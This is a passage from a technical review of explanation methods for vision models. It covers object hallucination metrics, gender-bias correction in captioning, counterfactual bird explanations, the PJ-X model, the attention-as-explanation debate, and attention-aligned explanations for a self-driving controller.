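The errors in FOIL are artificial. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, a measure of how often caption generators make such errors on their own. It covers 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. A program maps words such as "player" to an object type ("person") and checks whether that object appears in the image's object labels or in any of its human-written captions. CHAIR gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

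One photograph shows a woman talking on a mobile phone. A captioning system added that she was sitting on a bench, but one of the three objects in its caption, the bench, was not in the image. A second system's caption did not mention a bench. CIDEr, which the bird papers had used to measure image relevance, scored the false caption 0.87 and the accurate one 0.54.

Across the systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. They trained five systems both with and without reinforcement learning to raise the CIDEr score directly, and in three of them this training increased the share of such captions. In one of the three, TopDown, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The high CIDEr scores of the 2016 bird explanations are therefore weak evidence that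 the features they mention were visible.

Rohrbach and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors. They trained one network to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a caption generator described a plate of broccoli and mentioned a fork that wasn't in the image. The image network did not predict a fork, but the language network ranked "fork" first after "a plate of food with broccoli and a". The systems that mentioned the most absent objects tended to make errors like this one, which come from habits of phrasing. The bird generator has another source of such habits because it also receives the species name.

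An early mistake can also lead to others. Rohrbach and colleagues reran TopDown with the words for absent objects blocked, and found that the words after the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time. A false "cat", for instance, could lead to a false "chair". CHAIR is still in use, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to much longer image descriptions. CHAIR checks objects but not their colours, so it would not detect the error if a swallow were wrongly described as having a red belly.

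A word can also be correct without support from the right part of the image. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied caption generators that choose between "man" and "woman" based on the person's surroundings. For example, they write "man" for a person at a desk with a laptop. If most people at desks in the training photographs are men, this guess will often be right. The phrase-critic could not detect that the word was guessed from the surroundings, because it checks only whether the phrase fits the picture.

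Their remedy, the Equalizer, adds two terms to the usual captioning loss. For the first, they covered each person in a training image with a patch of the image's average colour and penalised any difference between the probabilities of the two words:

| p("woman" | covered image) − p("man" | covered image) |

When the person is hidden, the network should give "man" and "woman" equal probability. The second term applies to the uncovered image. If the human caption has "woman", the term is the probability of "man" divided by the probability of "woman", which is small when the network gives the correct word a much higher probability. The term depends only on this ratio, so the network can still give a high probability to "person".

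The Equalizer used the wrong gender word for 7.02% of images in a test set with about three men for every woman, compared with 12.83% for an ordinary generator. On a set with equal numbers of men and women, the error rate fell from 19.30% to 8.10%. Part of the gain came from using neutral words more often. In the first set, the share of images of men given a correct gendered word dropped from 75.05% to 59.02%. For images of women, wrong words fell from 34.11% to 12.99% and correct ones rose from 46.28% to 57.38%.

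Burns and colleagues also tested which parts of the image the words depended on. They blacked out one square of the image at a time, ran the captioning network again, and recorded how far the probability of the gendered word fell. For "man", the square with the largest effect lay on a person in 51.1% of cases with the Equalizer and 40.4% with the ordinary generator. When they completely covered the people in the test images, the Equalizer still produced "man" about twice as often as "woman". The bird papers contain no test that changes the image and observes the classifier's response.

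### Why not another species

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why one answer is right and not another, such as why a bird is a cardinal and not a scarlet tanager. Nobody had collected explanations of this kind, which would have required a separate reason for every species a bird does not belong to. In *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, Hendricks and colleagues assembled them from parts they already had.

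The program first chose a rival species by comparing features from a late layer of an image network to find the most similar photograph of a different species. The 2016 generator then wrote explanations for images of the rival, and the program collected the noun phrases from those explanations as candidate evidence. If the rival was a scarlet tanager, these might include "black wings". The phrase-critic scored each candidate against the original photograph, and the program took the phrase with the lowest score. Rules then negated the phrase and added an opening, giving "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings."

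Some of these sentences are more useful than the ordinary explanation. For a blue-winged warbler, the 2016 generator produced a description of a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointy beak, which would also fit a common yellowthroat. According to the new sentence, the bird is not a common yellowthroat because it does not have a black face. Human descriptions rarely mention that a face lacks black, so a generator trained on them would be unlikely to produce such a sentence by itself.

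Hendricks and colleagues measured errors by counting how often people's descriptions of the same image mentioned the supposedly missing feature. This happened for 7.37% of the sentences when the phrase-critic chose the phrase and for 16.26% when the program chose one of the rival's phrases at random. A simpler checker, which classified phrases as present or absent without locating them, had an error of 8.99%. All three figures are probably too low, because a visible feature counts as missing if no annotator mentioned it in those words.

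A second measure used the sentence classifier and not the image classifier. The sentence classifier identified the right species from 54.38% of the ordinary explanations. Adding a feature of the rival species, without the negation, should lower this accuracy, and it fell to 36.62% with the critic's phrases. It fell to 39.54% with random phrases from the rival species, so most of the drop came from mentioning any typical feature of that species.

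### Would black wings change the answer?

The abstract of the 2018 paper describes these explanations as naming attributes that "might change a classification decision if present in an image". On that reading, the sentence about the tanager implies that if the cardinal in the photograph had black wings, the classifier would be more likely to classify it as a scarlet tanager. The procedure establishes, with some error, that the generator associates black wings with tanagers and that the bird in the photograph lacks them, but it does not test whether black wings would affect the classifier's decision.

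*Grounding Visual Explanations* also words the same evidence another way, stating that a bird of the rival species "would have had a long flat bill". This is a claim about birds, whereas an explanation of the classifier has to describe how the feature affects its answer. The claim about birds can be true even if changing the feature would not change the answer. For example, a cardinal with black wings would still have a crest and a thick red bill, and a classifier that responds mainly to those, perhaps ignoring wing colour altogether, would still answer "cardinal".

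The direct test is to give the cardinal black wings and run the classifier again. Hendricks and colleagues wrote that changing only the wing colour would be preferable but was difficult in natural images. Earlier researchers had altered images to change a network's answer, but their alterations were generally too small for people to notice and did not correspond to a named feature. Burns and colleagues covered regions of the image, which can remove evidence but cannot add a convincing black wing. If the wing were crudely painted, it would be unclear whether the classifier had responded to the colour or to the edit.

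Later image generators made the test practical. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) used a diffusion model that can edit a photograph to match a written instruction. A language model listed attributes of birds, the diffusion model changed them one at a time, and a species classifier scored each picture before and after. On average, changing the colour of either the upperparts or the head moved the score by 0.55. Changing the beak shape moved it by 0.38, the wing colour by 0.26 and the feather texture by 0.04.

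So wing colour did affect that classifier, though only about half as much as the colour of the upperparts. The result does not carry over to the 2016 network, which is a different model, and an average over many birds does not show whether black wings would make a network classify one particular cardinal as a tanager. Kazimi and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They edited images of birds step by step to resemble a vermilion flycatcher and recorded the classifier's score for that species. At least in their tests on faces, two changes together sometimes had much more effect than either alone, so a sentence that names one missing feature may give only part of the reason.

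Such tests depend on the quality of the edits. Fifty people rated whether each edit to a bird had changed the intended attribute and nothing else, and the average was 3.16 out of 5. If a request for black wings also darkens the back, part of the change in score comes from the back.

Other researchers start from the answer they want the classifier to give and search for a small change to the image that produces it. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) finds the region that matters most to the classifier, then uses the classifier's gradients and a diffusion model to alter it realistically until the answer changes. The result is a picture, so someone still has to describe the difference in words. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the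 classifier into the image generator through a layer of named concepts, so that the edits follow features people can understand. Both methods reverse the order of the 2018 work, which started with the words and did not go on to change the classifier's answer.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates the whole cycle. The program, which uses a large language model, proposes a feature that a vision model may rely on, generates or edits images with and without it, and revises the proposal if the scores are not as expected. It found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. To check the program, Li and colleagues built 130 test models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach.

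They also made ten models that each depended on two features. The program found both features in 80% of cases when a model needed both, but in only 20% when either was enough. The second situation is likely to be common with birds, because any one of several markings may be enough to identify a species.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, found a related problem in classifiers that present their decisions as a sum of evidence from parts such as a wing or a head. These classifiers use vision transformers, networks that mix information from every patch of the image. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part with a flat colour, existing models still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the picture. They built a classifier that processes each part separately. Its explanations predicted the effect of removing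 a part much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the others.

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing experiment in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. They asked vision-language models to answer a question about a picture and explain the answer. A program then extracted the visual evidence cited in the explanation, used an image editor to change it, checked that the edit stayed within the right region, and asked the question again. One model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

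Ding and colleagues allow some edits to leave the answer unchanged. A response passes if both the answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture. A car without headlights is still recognisable from its tyres and windscreen, so the model may repeat its answer as long as it stops citing the headlights. On 300 image-question pairs, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, scored 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The answers fit the edited pictures more often than the explanations did.

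A model can fail because it misread the edited picture, and Ding and colleagues take a pass to mean only that no inconsistency was detected. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test that ties the explanation more closely to what affects the model's answer. The test removes an object from the image, measures how far the answer probabilities move, and checks whether the explanation mentions the objects whose removal moved them a lot. Across eight open models, explanations written after the answer mentioned these objects more consistently than reasoning written before it. An explanation written after the decision, as all the bird explanations are, can therefore track what influenced the answer, but a test of this kind is needed to find out whether it does.

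## Reasons written by people, and pointing to the evidence

The bird systems learned from descriptions, which a template then turned into reasons. For *Multimodal Explanations*, Park and colleagues asked people to write the reasons. A description of one photograph in their data mentions a gang of biker police riding in formation down a street. When asked why the answer to "Can these people arrest someone?" is yes, an annotator wrote that they are Vancouver police, which a banner on the motorcycles confirms. Unlike the description, which would be the same for any question about the picture, the reason gives the detail that answers this one.

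### Two collections of reasons

The first collection, VQA-X, builds on a standard set of questions about everyday photographs. Many of those questions leave little to explain, since it is hard to say, for example, why a banana is yellow. Park and colleagues therefore favoured questions that had earlier been rated as needing someone aged nine or over to answer. They also included complementary pairs, in which the same question has different answers for two similar photographs. VQA-X has 32,886 question-answer pairs and 41,817 explanations, which average fewer than nine words. Most training pairs have one explanation, and pairs for validation and testing have three.

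The second collection, ACT-X, has 18,030 images of 397 human activities, taken from YouTube videos. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words, without naming the activity. They wrote three explanations for each image, 54,090 in all. For a picture of a juggler, one annotator wrote that he has two balls in his hands while two are in the air. An existing description of the same picture includes his pink shirt and grey pants.

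For a sample of images in each collection, annotators also marked the regions that best justified the answer. Park and colleagues used these annotations, 6,000 each for VQA-X and ACT-X, only for evaluation.

Annotators received the correct answer and had to justify it. They never saw a model's decision, so their reasons are evidence of how people defend an answer, not of how a network reaches one. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, also point out that VQA-X has reasons only for correct answers. When a network answers wrongly, the dataset has no human justification of that answer for that picture.

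Some of the reasons also depend very little on the picture. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for systems of this kind, gives the example of a woman who is surfing "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". Anyone could guess this reason from the answer alone. A generator trained on such sentences can learn to write acceptable reasons while using little of the image, and it will then make mistakes on unusual images, such as one of a dog surfing. VQA-X is still used despite this, for example as test data in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025).

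### An answer, then a second look at the image

Park and colleagues call their system the Pointing and Justification model, or PJ-X. An answering network first predicts an answer. The explanation generator then uses the image, the question and that answer to produce a sentence and an attention map.

The answering network uses an LSTM to turn the question into a list of numbers, q. It combines q with the features x_i of each of the 196 image regions:

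z_i = (W₁x_i + b₁) ⊙ q

W₁ and b₁ are learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, so a feature counts for most when it is large in both. From these, soft attention produces a weight α_i for each region. The network then computes

(α₁x₁ + … + α₁₉₆x₁₉₆) ⊙ q

and uses the result to choose among the 3,000 most common answers. Activity recognition has no question, so q is a list of ones, and the network chooses among the 397 activities.

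The explanation generator turns the chosen answer into another list of numbers, a, and combines it with the features of each region:

e_i = (W₂z_i + b₂) ⊙ a

A second step of soft attention turns these into a new set of weights, β_i. Leaving out some steps that rescale the numbers, the LSTM that writes the sentence receives

(W₃(β₁x₁ + … + β₁₉₆x₁₉₆) + b₃) ⊙ (W₄q + b₄) ⊙ a

Neither of the generator's formulas includes the weights α_i. The generator receives the final answer and z_i, which the answering network computes before it applies any attention, so it has no record of which regions the answering network weighted most.

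The answer also influences where the new map points. In an invented example, the question is "Is this a healthy meal?" and the picture shows vegetables and a hot dog. Let z be (2, 0) for the vegetables and (0, 2) for the hot dog, and let a be (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". For simplicity, ignore W₂ and b₂ and score each region by adding the products of the matching entries in z and a. With the answer "yes", the vegetables score 2 and the hot dog 0, and softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With the answer "no", the weights are swapped. In each case the map points to the food that supports the answer, although the picture and the question are the same.

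The generator learned the weights β_i from the human sentences, without labels showing where to point. Giving weight to the right regions makes the next word in a person's sentence easier to predict, so training shifts the map towards the things that people mention.

### How the sentences compared with people's

To test the generated explanations, Park and colleagues randomly chose from each collection 1,000 items for which the model had given the correct answer. Three people compared each generated explanation with a human one, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often at least two of the three judged the generated explanation as good or better.

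| System | Training sentences | Attention in the generator | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 bird method | descriptions | no | not tested | 17.4% |
| PJ-X | descriptions | yes | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| PJ-X | reasons | no | 40.1% | 21.4% |
| PJ-X | reasons | yes | 45.1% | 38.2% |

Ties count in the system's favour, so sentences that people liked as much as human ones should score about 50% or more. On VQA-X, the full system came close to 50%.

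Park and colleagues conclude that descriptions are not enough to train an explanation system. On VQA-X, training on reasons instead of descriptions added 10.6 points, which supports their conclusion. For the activities in ACT-X, the improvement depended on having both reasons and attention. Training on reasons added 15.3 points when the generator had attention, but a generator without attention scored only 21.4% after training on reasons, slightly less than one with attention that had trained on descriptions.

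The percentages also depend on how the test was run. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reported the same automatic scores for the full system on ACT-X, but a human rating of 26.4%. That test used 250 images and apparently did not exclude those the model had got wrong, which may be harder to explain. On ACT-X, the four systems ranked in the same order in both tests. On VQA-X, however, the version without attention scored slightly higher than the full system in the earlier test (34.4% to 33.6%), so the benefit of attention there is less certain.

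The preprint has two further results on how much the generator uses its inputs. On VQA-X, an ordinary caption generator, trained on the same reasons but without the question or answer, was rated at 19.2%, against 33.6% for PJ-X. This is unsurprising, since one photograph can have several questions and each needs a different reason. The second result is less favourable, since 29.7% of the generated sentences on VQA-X were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66% on ACT-X. Park and colleagues suggest that VQA-X, then a smaller collection, had too little variety, with only one explanation per training item.

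A copied sentence can still be true of the new picture, and some examples indicate that the generator does use the image. Two photographs have the same question, "Where is this picture taken?", and the same answer, "Airport", but one explanation mentions planes and trucks and the other mentions a baggage carousel. This is better evidence than the complementary pairs, where the answer changes along with the picture. PJ-X explains that one scene is a zoo because there are "animals in an enclosure" and that another is not because the zebras are in a green field, but the different answers could account for much of the difference between the explanations.

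*e-ViL* later tested PJ-X, retrained with different image features. Judges answered each question themselves and then rated how well the explanation justified the answer, on a four-step scale from 0 to 100. As in the original test, they rated only explanations of correct answers. On VQA-X, PJ-X's explanations scored 65.4 and human explanations scored 84.5. Across three datasets, judges marked 25.0% of PJ-X's explanations as untrue to the image and 26.4% as insufficient to justify the answer.

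Automatic scores give some idea of what happens to the others. On ACT-X, the generator's sentences had a CIDEr score of 58.7 when it received the correct activity and 22.0 when it received the activity the classifier had predicted. The human reference sentences all justify the correct activity, so an explanation of a wrong prediction matches them poorly. Park and colleagues reasonably take the drop as a sign that explanations are consistent with predictions. It also means that the sentences a user would see on ACT-X were often much further from the human ones than the rating of 38.2% suggests. On VQA-X, the score fell only from 73.4 to 71.3.

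### Two maps of the same picture

PJ-X produces two attention maps for each picture, one for the answer and one for the explanation. Park and colleagues used rank correlation to compare these maps with the regions people had marked. They ranked the 196 regions of each map by weight and measured how well the ranking agreed with the human one. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

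| Attention map | VQA-X | ACT-X | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering network | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Explanation generator | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) introduced an earlier dataset, VQA-HAT, for which people sharpened the parts of a blurred photograph needed to answer a question. Two of its results give context for the figures in the last column. Different people's maps had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. A fixed map that favoured the centre of every picture reached 0.46, higher than either of PJ-X's maps, because people tend to ask about things in the middle of a photograph.

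Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations improves pointing. The explanation map does match the regions people marked better than the answering network's map does. The difference is largest for activities, where the answering network's map had almost no relation to the marked regions. A second measure, earth mover's distance, is based on how much weight one would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. By this measure, the activity classifier's map was 4.78 from the human regions, further than a map with equal weight everywhere (3.25), while the explanation map was 2.54 away.

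The explanation map agrees better with people, but a different map produced the answer. The examples in the 2018 paper pair each sentence with the explanation map, which is computed in a second pass over the picture, after the answer is known. Suppose PJ-X correctly labels a picture "mowing lawn" and highlights the mower. The classifier may have given most of its weight to something else, and the low correlation on ACT-X suggests that this was common. A user who takes the highlighted mower as the reason for the label could be mistaken, even though the label, the sentence and the map all fit the picture.

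The 2016 preprint shows this much more clearly because it prints both maps side by side. For a picture of a skier, the answering network's map covers the skis and legs, while the explanation map covers other evidence that the sentence mentions. Park and colleagues wrote that the model "need not attend to the same evidence" when it decides and when it justifies. The two maps had a correlation of 0.46 on VQA-X, which the researchers considered high. They regarded the answering network's map as introspective and useful for debugging, and the explanation map as better for showing evidence that agrees with human justifications.

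Agreement with people is therefore as poor a test of faithfulness for maps as it is for sentences. If a classifier recognises lawn mowing from the trees in the background, a faithful map will highlight the trees and score low on agreement with people. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) makes the same point about newer systems. The regions that mattered to two versions of the LLaVA model correlated at about −0.2 with the human maps in VQA-HAT, and the paper treats this as a fact about the models instead of an error to correct.

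Wu and Mooney tried to make explanations rely on the same parts of an image as the answers. Their explanation generator receives image features that the answering network's attention has already weighted. They also filtered the human reasons in VQA-X with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image contributes to an output. They left a reason out of the training if the parts that contributed to it differed too much from those that contributed to the answer. In one example, the answer depended on the surfer, so they rejected a reason that was mainly about the waves.

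About 30% of the human reasons could not be traced to the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer. Wu and Mooney suggest that these reasons may not have matched what the answering network used, or that their generator may not have learned to connect the words with the right parts of the image. Training on the filtered reasons raised the average similarity between the parts behind the answer and those behind the generated sentence from 0.38 to 0.45. Adding a loss term that rewards this similarity raised it to 0.56.

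### Guessing whether the model was right

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people judge the system. Participants saw an image, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer, and had to guess whether the model had been right. The model was right in half of the cases, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| What participants saw | VQA-X | ACT-X |
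|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| PJ-X trained on descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| PJ-X without attention | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full PJ-X | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The paper does not give the number of participants or guesses. All eight figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 guesses per figure. If so, the full system beat the version trained on descriptions by only seven guesses on VQA-X, which could be chance, but the gains over no explanation are large enough that chance is an unlikely cause.

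Explanations could produce these gains without helping people understand the model, because the generator writes its sentence to fit the hidden answer and can therefore reveal it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Does the guy look happy?" The correct answer is no, but the model answered yes and gave the reason "because he has a smile on his face". A participant who reads this reason next to the correct answer can tell that the model must have said yes and was wrong, without knowing how the model works or looking at the photograph.

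Activities are even easier to give away. In another example, a man is painting the inside of a house, but the model predicts vacuuming, and its explanation is that he is pushing a vacuum cleaner. Annotators had avoided naming the activity, but the objects they mentioned usually identified it. This may be why explanations raised accuracy by 29 points on ACT-X but only 12.5 on VQA-X. A program that printed the hidden answer would raise accuracy even more without explaining anything, since participants could compare that answer with the correct one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this problem leakage and propose a measure that corrects for it.

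The test therefore shows that the explanations carry information about the model's answer. This matters because an explanation that justified the correct answer, whatever answer the model gave, would be misleading. The test does not show that the explanations carry information about how the model arrived at its answer. It also differs from ordinary use, in which people see the model's answer but do not have the correct one. Someone who reads "yes, because he has a smile on his face" can look for the smile and reject the answer if there isn't one. Park and colleagues did not measure how often people catch mistakes this way.

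Leakage also makes it hard to diagnose a model's mistake from its explanation. In the 2016 preprint, a model wrongly answers no to "Should we stop?" and gives the reason "Because the light is green". Park and colleagues suggest that the model mistook a red light for a green one. They may be right, but a generator that receives the question and the answer "no" could write the same sentence regardless of how the answering network interpreted the light. In another example, the model says that a swimming bear is eating "because it is hungry and likes food". This reason describes nothing in the picture and seems to come entirely from the answer.

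*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment with explanations that do not state a reason for the answer. Participants guessed whether a question-answering model would be right, using attention maps, Grad-CAM heat maps, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers but not the answers. None of these produced a statistically significant improvement. Practice with feedback did, however: people who learned the outcome after each of 50 examples were 13 points more accurate than people who did not, whose accuracy was 62.7%. The experiment used a different model and only seven questions, so the comparison with PJ-X is loose, but the result is what one would expect if much of PJ-X's gain came from leakage.

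Explanations can probably help in other ways too. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reports another guessing study, with 90 people and more than 10,000 trials. Every group that received explanations, including one that saw only attention maps, was more accurate than the group without them, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system's answer was wrong. An attention map does not state the answer, but if it highlights the sky when the question is about a girl's skates, a person has good reason to expect a mistake.

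## Tying sentences to what a driving network attends to

PJ-X computed one attention map to answer a question and another to explain the answer, so the evidence it highlighted in the explanation could differ from the evidence behind the answer. In their work on driving, Kim and colleagues tried to make the two maps agree. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) had already built a steering network with attention and tested whether the regions it attended to affected the steering.

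### A steering network with attention

The steering network takes frames from a camera behind the windscreen and predicts how sharply the car should turn. It learned from about 16 hours of recorded human driving in three datasets, mostly on highways in clear daylight. A convolutional network converts each frame into a 10-by-20 grid of regions, with 64 numbers for each region, and soft attention gives each region a weight.

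PJ-X added the weighted regions together into one list, but Kim and Canny kept the 200 weighted lists side by side, 12,800 numbers in all, because this made the predictions much more accurate. An LSTM combines these numbers with its memory of earlier frames. The output is the inverse of the turning radius, so it is zero on a straight course and grows as the curve tightens.

Attention did not make the steering worse. On test recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average error with attention was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a setting that controls how widely the attention spreads. The average error for a similar network without attention was 2.58 degrees.

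The attention maps often highlighted lane markings, guard rails and vehicles ahead, which human drivers also watch. They also highlighted trees and bushes in places where road signs commonly stand. Kim and Canny argue that the attention step has to pass on everything that might matter, and later layers then determine what does. On this account, the maps highlight regions that could influence the steering, including some that have no effect on it.

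### Masking one patch at a time

Kim and Canny added a step they call causal filtering to find out which candidates mattered. The program scatters 500 points over the attention map across several frames, more densely where the weights are higher. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring points into patches, which the paper calls blobs, and draws an outline around each. For each patch, the program blacks out the pixels inside the outline, runs the network again and compares the result with the original. If the patch made no difference, the program deletes it from the map.

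On the Comma.ai recordings, 62% of the highlighted patches had no causal effect on the steering. The figure was 58% on recordings from a Hyundai research centre. A passenger who took every highlighted patch as a reason for the steering would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

The percentages depend on what counts as an effect, which the paper describes in two ways. The introduction refers to the effect on the network's output, but the detailed account of the method defines it as the loss in prediction accuracy. The two can differ. If masking a patch moves the steering from one degree left of the human driver's choice to one degree right of it, the output changes by two degrees but the size of the error stays the same.

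Masking patches one at a time can also miss real causes. If the lane markings on either side of the car are each enough to keep it on course, blacking out one of them changes nothing, and the program may delete both. Li and colleagues' automated search for the features a model relies on had the same difficulty when either of two features was enough. Masking could also make an irrelevant patch look like a cause, because a black shape on the road is unlike anything in the training recordings and could itself disturb the steering. The test is still much better evidence than the map alone, but 62% and 58% are rough figures.

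### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers soon argued over the same question. Their networks classified texts but used the same mechanism, with softmax weights on words or sentences instead of image regions. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that such weights do not explain a network's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

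Jain and Wallace had two kinds of evidence. First, they compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The other measures agreed well with one another, but attention did not agree strongly with them. Second, they took trained networks and searched, for each text, for very different attention weights that would produce almost the same prediction, which they found easily. They reasoned that if a network rates a film review as positive whether the weight falls on "brilliant" or on some unrelated word, the weight on "brilliant" cannot faithfully explain the rating.

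Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first kind of evidence convincing but disputed the second. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and chosen new weights separately for each text, which allows so much freedom that some alternative set of weights is almost bound to exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first false, since attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

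Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed a stricter test, training a whole second network to make the same predictions as the first but with different attention weights. This was possible, though the weights could not differ as much from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. On film reviews, one such network was as accurate as the original.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter for judging a review, but this is only indirect evidence of what the network did with those words. They concluded that attention's value as an explanation depends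 on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that people who want a single faithful account should be wary of attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones. Accuracy hardly changed on two sets of news articles, so they set those datasets aside, on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Kim and Canny had reported as a good result that their network steered about as well with attention as without it. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, that result is a reason to doubt how much the attention map explains.

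The experiment closest to causal filtering is in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019). Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and reran the network's last layer. When the attention was over the sentences of a text, the decision stayed the same for at least 84% of the texts in each of four datasets. One likely reason is that several sentences in a text, such as a question about sport, may each be enough to identify the topic. Still, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance.

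Later work has kept to this middle position. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, describes Jain and Wallace's claim as "refined rather than overturned". It compares attention with the measured effect of removing each source of information. With the same attention mechanism, the correlation between the two was 0.62 in one test condition and −0.28 in another, where it was too weak to distinguish from zero. The paper recommends treating a heat map as an explanation only after an intervention has confirmed it. Kim and Canny had run such interventions for steering in 2017, but the system that put the explanations into words did not include that step.

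### The controller of 2018

Kim and colleagues trained a new controller that predicts the car's acceleration as well as its change of course. Its input is the latest four camera frames, sampled ten times a second, navigation data, and measurements of the car's motion. The image features form a 12-by-20 grid of regions. This time the controller adds up the weighted regions, as PJ-X does, and passes the sum to an LSTM.

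Training minimises the following loss, added up over the frames:

(a − â)² + (c − ĉ)² + λ_c H(α)

Here a and c are the acceleration and change of course that the human driver chose, and â and ĉ are the controller's predictions. H(α) is the entropy of the attention map, which is zero if one region has all the weight and largest if all 240 regions have the same weight. Raising λ_c therefore produces sparser maps.

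Sparser attention maps are easier to read, but they made the controller less accurate. The average error in acceleration was 2.29 metres per second squared with λ_c at 0, 2.68 with λ_c at 100, and 5.02 with λ_c at 1,000. The corresponding errors in course were 6.06, 6.17 and 6.94 degrees.

The attention map also leaves out some of what the controller uses. Kim and colleagues compared their controller with a version of the earlier attention network that had only one frame and no motion or navigation data. The earlier network's errors were 6.87 metres per second squared and 10.2 degrees, compared with 2.29 and 6.06 for the new controller. The three extra frames may account for part of this improvement, but the other inputs probably matter a great deal. If the controller predicts braking mainly because the car is already slowing down, the attention map will still highlight some regions of the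 image, even though none of them is the reason.

### Three versions of the explanation generator

The explanation generator works on a clip of video instead of a single picture. For every frame it has a list of image features, y_t, already weighted by a spatial attention map. A second kind of attention, over time, then mixes the frames afresh for each word:

z_k = β_{k,1} y₁ + β_{k,2} y₂ + … + β_{k,T} y_T

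The weight β_{k,t} determines how much frame t contributes to word k, and T is the number of frames. The generator also receives the controller's two outputs, the predicted acceleration and change of course. An LSTM then generates a description of the action and a reason for it as one sequence, with a separator between them, for example "The car slows down" followed by "because it is approaching a stop sign".

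Kim and colleagues compared three versions, which differ in where the generator's spatial map comes from. With strong alignment, the generator shares the controller's map by receiving the weighted features that the controller used. With weak alignment, the generator computes its own map, and training penalises differences from the controller's. The unaligned version also computes its own map, but without the penalty. Kim and colleagues call the unaligned version's sentences rationalizations and those of the other two introspective explanations.

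The penalty for weak alignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

L_a = λ_a Σ_t Σ_i α^c_{t,i} (log α^c_{t,i} − log α^j_{t,i})

In this formula, α^c_{t,i} is the controller's weight for region i in frame t, α^j_{t,i} is the generator's weight for the same region, and λ_a sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero if the maps are identical.

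The penalty is asymmetric because the controller's weight multiplies each term. In an invented example, a frame has only two regions, a traffic light and a parked van. If the controller gives the light 0.99 and the van 0.01, and the generator gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.64. If the controller instead gives each 0.5, and the generator gives the light 0.99 and the van 0.01, the divergence is 1.61. The penalty is larger when the generator neglects a region the controller attends to than when it adds one the controller neglects. A weakly aligned generator therefore has some freedom to use parts of the scene that the controller almost ignored.

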